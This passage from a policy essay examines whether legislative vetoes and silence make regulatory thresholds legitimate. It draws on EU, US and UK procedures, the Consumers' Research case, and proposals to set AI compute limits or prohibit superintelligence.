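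An AI evaluator has the same problem when testing whether a model helps novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the evaluator requires a large difference between novices with and without the model before calling the model dangerous, more of the dangerous models will pass. Legislators who later read "no significant effect" may not realise that the evaluator has already decided how to balance missed dangers against false alarms.

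In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. For example, an adviser who must sort risk estimates into "low", "medium" and "high" has to decide where a borderline estimate belongs, and may reasonably consider the consequences of an error.

Jeffrey was probably right about who should choose L, even if experts cannot keep every value judgement out of p. Rudner wanted scientists to state precisely which value judgements they had made, and he did not think the problem entitled them to follow their own preferences. A legislature that received such a statement with each proposed threshold could dispute those judgements without pretending to correct the science.

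### Participation, results and process

Political scientists often judge legitimacy by standards that Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt developed in writing about the EU. Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from participation, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from results that serve the public. Schmidt added the quality of the process in between, including how open and accountable it is and whether outsiders are heard. In Schmidt's view, a good process cannot make up for excluding people or for bad results, but a secretive or biased process can discredit a decision even when participation and results are good.

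A veto meets the participation standard only if elected members have a practical chance to block a threshold and voters can find out how they used it. The European Parliament's veto comes closest to meeting this standard. In the UK, MPs often cannot get a vote on a negative instrument, while peers can get one but are not elected.

Judged by its results, a veto is worth having only if it removes bad thresholds more often than good ones and doesn't delay necessary updates. The evidence is thin and not encouraging. After the vetoes, the EU still had no percentage threshold for nanomaterials, and the United States had no general threshold for payment apps. Someone who judges vetoes this way might prefer to leave the number to a competent agency.

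A fair process requires objectors to give reasons that others can check, and to follow rules they did not change for the case at hand. The European Parliament explains its objections in its resolutions. The wording of a US disapproval resolution is fixed and includes no reasons, so members of Congress can give theirs only in debate. When the Commission changes a threshold after private talks with a few members of the European Parliament, participation and results may both improve, but outsiders cannot see who asked for what.

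*Assessing the Post-Lisbon European Union's System of Delegated Powers at Fifteen* (Hofmann, Coman-Kund and Xhaferri, 2024) describes a long European dispute along these lines. One side wanted the Commission to work almost like a technical agency supervised by national governments, while the other wanted Parliament to supervise it. The Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament its veto over delegated acts, but the paper concludes that the conflict over democratic oversight continues. Technical supervision suits estimates of p and parliamentary supervision suits choices of L and c, but a compute threshold combines all three in one figure.

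An executive can have democratic authority of its own. In a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the label "unaccountable bureaucrats" doesn't fit agencies that the president controls, because voters can punish the president for what they do. He was more worried about independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss. On this view, the under secretary who would raise thresholds under the FRONTIER Act has some democratic backing before Congress considers a veto, though it is limited because few people would choose a president based on a technical threshold. European voters cannot directly dismiss the Commission, so a veto matters more in the EU.

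If no public body sets a number, AI companies will set their own. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces their current safety frameworks to commitments that 16 developers signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Governments at the summit wanted to define the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set of such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. Even a rarely used legislative veto over a public threshold gives citizens more say than that developer's process did.

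### Whether silence counts as consent

According to the argument that a veto legitimises a threshold, legislators who could have objected, and knew enough to do so, consented on behalf of the people who elected them when they stayed silent.

Silence can express consent, but the conditions for that seldom hold when legislators consider a threshold. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who announces the time of the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Everyone in the room understands what silence will mean, has time to speak and has little to lose by objecting.

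Whether legislators could have objected depends heavily on the country. In the European Union, either the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act alone if it can assemble the high majority required. In the United States, even Cramer, who defends the Congressional Review Act, says that success takes a "near-perfect set of circumstances": a president aligned with a majority in Congress, a rule finished at the last moment, and members willing to win over their colleagues. If the president supports a threshold, Congress's failure to cancel it is very weak evidence of what Congress thinks. In Britain, MPs depend on ministers for time to debate, and peers have a convention against using their veto.

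Members often don't know enough to object, either. During the payment apps debate, one speaker cited the number of companies an earlier draft would have covered. The European Parliament got the Commission's explanation of the nanomaterials figures four months after it voted. A defender of the argument can answer that legislatures divide their work, so it's reasonable for other members to trust a specialist committee that studied a number and raised no objection. This only works if someone on the committee did check the number. For a compute threshold, that person would need to know roughly how many models lie between the old figure and the new one, and outside forecasts have differed enormously.

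A threshold's survival is strong evidence of legislative consent only if members usually block the thresholds they dislike. Suppose a majority would reject half of all thresholds if members studied every one. If the legislature blocks 90% of those it would reject, a threshold that survives has about a 91% chance of being acceptable to the majority. If it blocks only 2% of them, the chance is about 50.5%, barely above the 50% chance before any review. A low veto rate is not enough to distinguish these cases. Where agencies adjust their numbers in advance to avoid a veto, more proposals will be acceptable to begin with, but the evidence of consent then comes from the bargaining rather than from the lack of a veto.

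Even an informed member who could object to a threshold may stay silent without approving of it, because the alternative is worse. A member who wants a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might accept 10²⁶ if a veto would leave no threshold at all. Accepting a threshold when it covers a handful of models also does not mean the legislature agrees that it should cover 200 a few years later.

The law can give silence legal effect without assuming that anyone agrees. *Consumers' Research* concerned the rate that American telecommunications companies pay into a fund for phone and internet services. Every quarter, the private company that administers the fund estimates the fund's costs and the industry's revenue. The FCC uses these estimates to calculate and announce a rate. If the agency takes no action within 14 days, its regulations treat the rate as approved. In December 2021 the FCC announced a rate of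 25.2%. Objectors asked for 0%, the agency did nothing, and 25.2% took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme, reversing the Fifth Circuit, an appeals court that had complained that the public could not tell whether Congress, the agency or the private company was responsible for the amount.

Cramer opens an essay on the Congressional Review Act with a warning from Dick Armey, a former House majority leader, that if Congress doesn't use the Act, the bureaucracy may decide that "our silence constitutes approval". The Act forbids courts and agencies to draw that conclusion, which is sensible given how hard it is to pass a resolution of disapproval.

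A veto can make legislators responsible for a threshold. Voters can fairly ask a member who had a real chance to block it why they let it through. This is a weaker claim than saying the member consented, and it fails for an MP if ministers never allowed the Commons to debate the MP's motion. Requiring approval avoids having to interpret silence, because members must vote. But it does not make them better informed, as the British habit of approving instruments after twenty minutes of debate suggests.

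### The charge of politicisation

Critics say vetoes politicise technical decisions. They argue that members object to a rule because of who issued it or who lobbied them, and that members must reject good provisions along with bad ones. They say an agency left alone would judge the threshold on its merits.

"Politicise" can mean two things. One is that a new majority values L or c differently from the last one, which is the kind of change elections are meant to allow. The other is that a majority distorts the evidence by denying p because it dislikes the cost of acting on it. A legislature can use a veto for either purpose.

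The partisan pattern of American vetoes doesn't show whether they make thresholds legitimate or politicise them, since a new majority may sincerely care less about the harms that its opponents' rules were meant to prevent. The handling of the California waivers is harder to excuse. In The Regulatory Review, Jones and Revesz note that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, recognised early in 2025 that overruling the parliamentarian would weaken the filibuster, which means most bills need 60 votes. He changed his position that spring. Jones and Revesz also expect future administrations of either party to retaliate by asking the GAO to classify many old decisions as rules so that Congress can cancel them. Even if every majority were sincere, a developer planning a two-year project would struggle with a compute threshold that moved each time power changed hands.

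Lobbying tends to push thresholds up, because developers can pay people to tell legislators about c, while the strangers who would bear the harm are mostly unaware of the risk. Exceptions include the banks that wanted a low threshold for the payment apps competing with them.

All-or-nothing votes make it hard to tell a disagreement about values from a denial of evidence. If Congress rejects a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the agency can't tell whether members doubted its estimate of p, put a different value on L, or disliked a reporting duty elsewhere in the rule, so it doesn't know whether to return with better evidence or a different number. European resolutions at least state objections that the regulator can answer.

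The charge of politicisation is weakest where it assumes that an agency would otherwise judge the number on its merits. The Biden White House decided when to finish rules partly by calculating what the next Congress might cancel, and Jones and Revesz count this as a success. British ministers banned nitrous oxide against their advisers' recommendation. France and Germany pressed for a higher AI threshold to help their own companies. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Consumers' Research*, industry insiders and groups that benefit from the American telecommunications fund hold a supermajority on the board of the private company that administers it.

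The justices disagreed about how fast that fund had grown. Gorsuch compared 1998 with 2024 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation. The majority began with 1999, which was fair because some of the programmes were only starting up in 1998, and found an increase from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion, about 14%. Neither figure was false, but each side's choice of starting year supported its view of whether the agency was out of control.

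Executives distort numbers too, but courts can do more about it than when legislatures do. An American agency must usually explain its rule, and judges can strike the rule down if the agency ignored the evidence. The Congressional Review Act largely prevents judges from reviewing Congress's decision to disapprove a rule. But senators vote in public, while much of the White House's review of agency rules happens in private.

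The charge of politicisation is strongest against the American procedure, where the timing of votes is partisan, the text of the resolution is fixed, and there is little judicial review. It is weaker in the EU, where votes often cross party lines and objectors state their reasons. In Britain, Parliament rejects instruments so rarely that most of the political pressure on a threshold comes from ministers.

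### When the threshold concerns superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released a Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, and lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full one-sentence text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

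The two conditions correspond roughly to p and to the values on the other side of the calculation, but the first also involves values. Scientists would have to decide how sure they must be before calling superintelligence safe. Rudner raised the same question about the first atomic explosion, where less was at stake. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would put such a prohibition into practice, suggest more specific conditions for ending it, including a research field with years of success at solving problems of AI control, an established consensus that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse.

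The calculation also works differently when the possible harm is extinction. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A prohibition that removed the risk but cost $100 trillion in lost benefits would be worthwhile if p exceeded 0.125%, or 1 in 800. For someone who expected superintelligence to bring a hundred times those benefits, p would have to exceed 12.5%. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. That is far above the lower figure and just below the higher one, so the decision could depend on c, the value of the lost benefits, which nobody can measure.

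Experts have less authority than usual over p here. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These answers are informed opinions, because there are no past superintelligences to count in the way a toxicologist can count tumours.

Most of the people at risk could not vote for the legislature that made the decision. A member of the US Congress who counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States would need p to exceed about 3% for a $100 trillion prohibition to be worth its cost, more than 20 times the figure for the whole world. Future generations have no vote anywhere, and including them would make L much larger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose signatories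 around the world want clear, verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks. Setting a threshold internationally would take account of more people but would not necessarily give them more say. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, for example, the United States and China would initially decide for everyone.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring powers their treaty requires. They answer that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Both outcomes are poor by the participation standard, but a treaty would leave time to improve the arrangements.

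A disapproval veto works badly when a decision's effects can't be reversed. American and British rules often take effect while legislators are still deciding whether to object. If a minister raised a limit and Parliament annulled the increase a month later, a developer might already have trained a model that the original limit was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop dangerous systems before training, because controlling how people use a finished model would require much more intrusive measures.

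The Statement's default outcome is that the prohibition continues, so lifting it would need something like an approval requirement. A legislature's failure to object within 40 days could not reasonably count as strong public buy-in. The signatories do not say what would count as buy-in. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' polling 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. A poll can show that people want caution, but not which compute limit they would accept. A recorded legislative vote, after an election in which the subject was an issue, would be better evidence, though only for that country's public.

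### Delegating the measurement but not the prohibition

A legislature could settle the question of values by voting on the prohibition itself, and let an agency decide only how to measure compliance. The objection is that the agency's choice of measure would still determine whether a developer near the line could go ahead. Suppose a law bans work towards superintelligence and an agency decides that this means training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned from carrying it out, but would have been allowed to if the agency had chosen 10²⁵. MIRI's draft treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded its limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

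American judges have the same argument about Congress's power to delegate. In *Consumers' Research*, Gorsuch and two other justices supported the challengers' demand for a cap or a fixed rate, because they thought only elected representatives may decide which taxes the government collects and at what rates. The majority answered that a numerical limit can fail to constrain an agency. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the agency collect up to $5 trillion but could not tell it to collect a "sufficient" amount for a carefully defined purpose.

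The majority thought "sufficient" set a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following the instruction by ordering 500 pizzas. By the same reasoning, a law that let an agency choose any compute limit up to 10³⁰ FLOP would restrict almost nothing, even though it included a number. A law that told the agency to set the limit no lower than necessary to prevent superintelligence would give judges a standard to enforce.

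However, they might not be able to enforce much of it. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and that they chose a low limit because setting one too high could be catastrophic. An agency facing the same uncertainty could choose a limit a thousand times higher. For the agency to decide only a question of measurement, legislators would have to say whether they would rather set the limit too low or too high, or what probability of disaster they would tolerate.

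Every threshold matters to someone close to it, so the objection goes too far if it rules out delegating any number that does. A better test is how widely the agency's options differ. An agency is mostly measuring when it picks between two accepted ways of counting a model's compute that differ by a factor of two. But if the parent law would permit limits a thousandfold apart, the agency is deciding how far the prohibition reaches, which members who voted only for the principle have not decided.

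The U.S. Supreme Court applies a similar idea loosely. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision will affect the whole economy than when it defines a small technical term, such as which grain elevators count as "country" elevators. But the Court has found the guidance inadequate in only two cases, both in 1935. European judges instead decide whether a matter is essential, and if it is, the legislature cannot delegate it, however much guidance it gives. They would therefore be more likely than American judges to strike down a power to change the threshold at which a ban on AI development applies. The Commission's existing power over the 10²⁵ threshold is easier to defend, because crossing that threshold leads to testing and reporting duties rather than a prohibition.

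Kavanaugh suggested that independent agencies might have to submit their rules to Congress for approval before they take effect. Members would then vote on the number as well as the principle, which would meet the objection about margins but cause a delay each time the number changed. He also pointed out that American courts normally presume Congress has not handed over decisions of great economic and political significance unless it clearly says so. The Supreme Court has not applied that presumption to national security or foreign policy, where the president usually has wide discretion. A government could easily present a limit on superintelligence as a matter of national security, and the courts might then do less to keep the decision with Congress.
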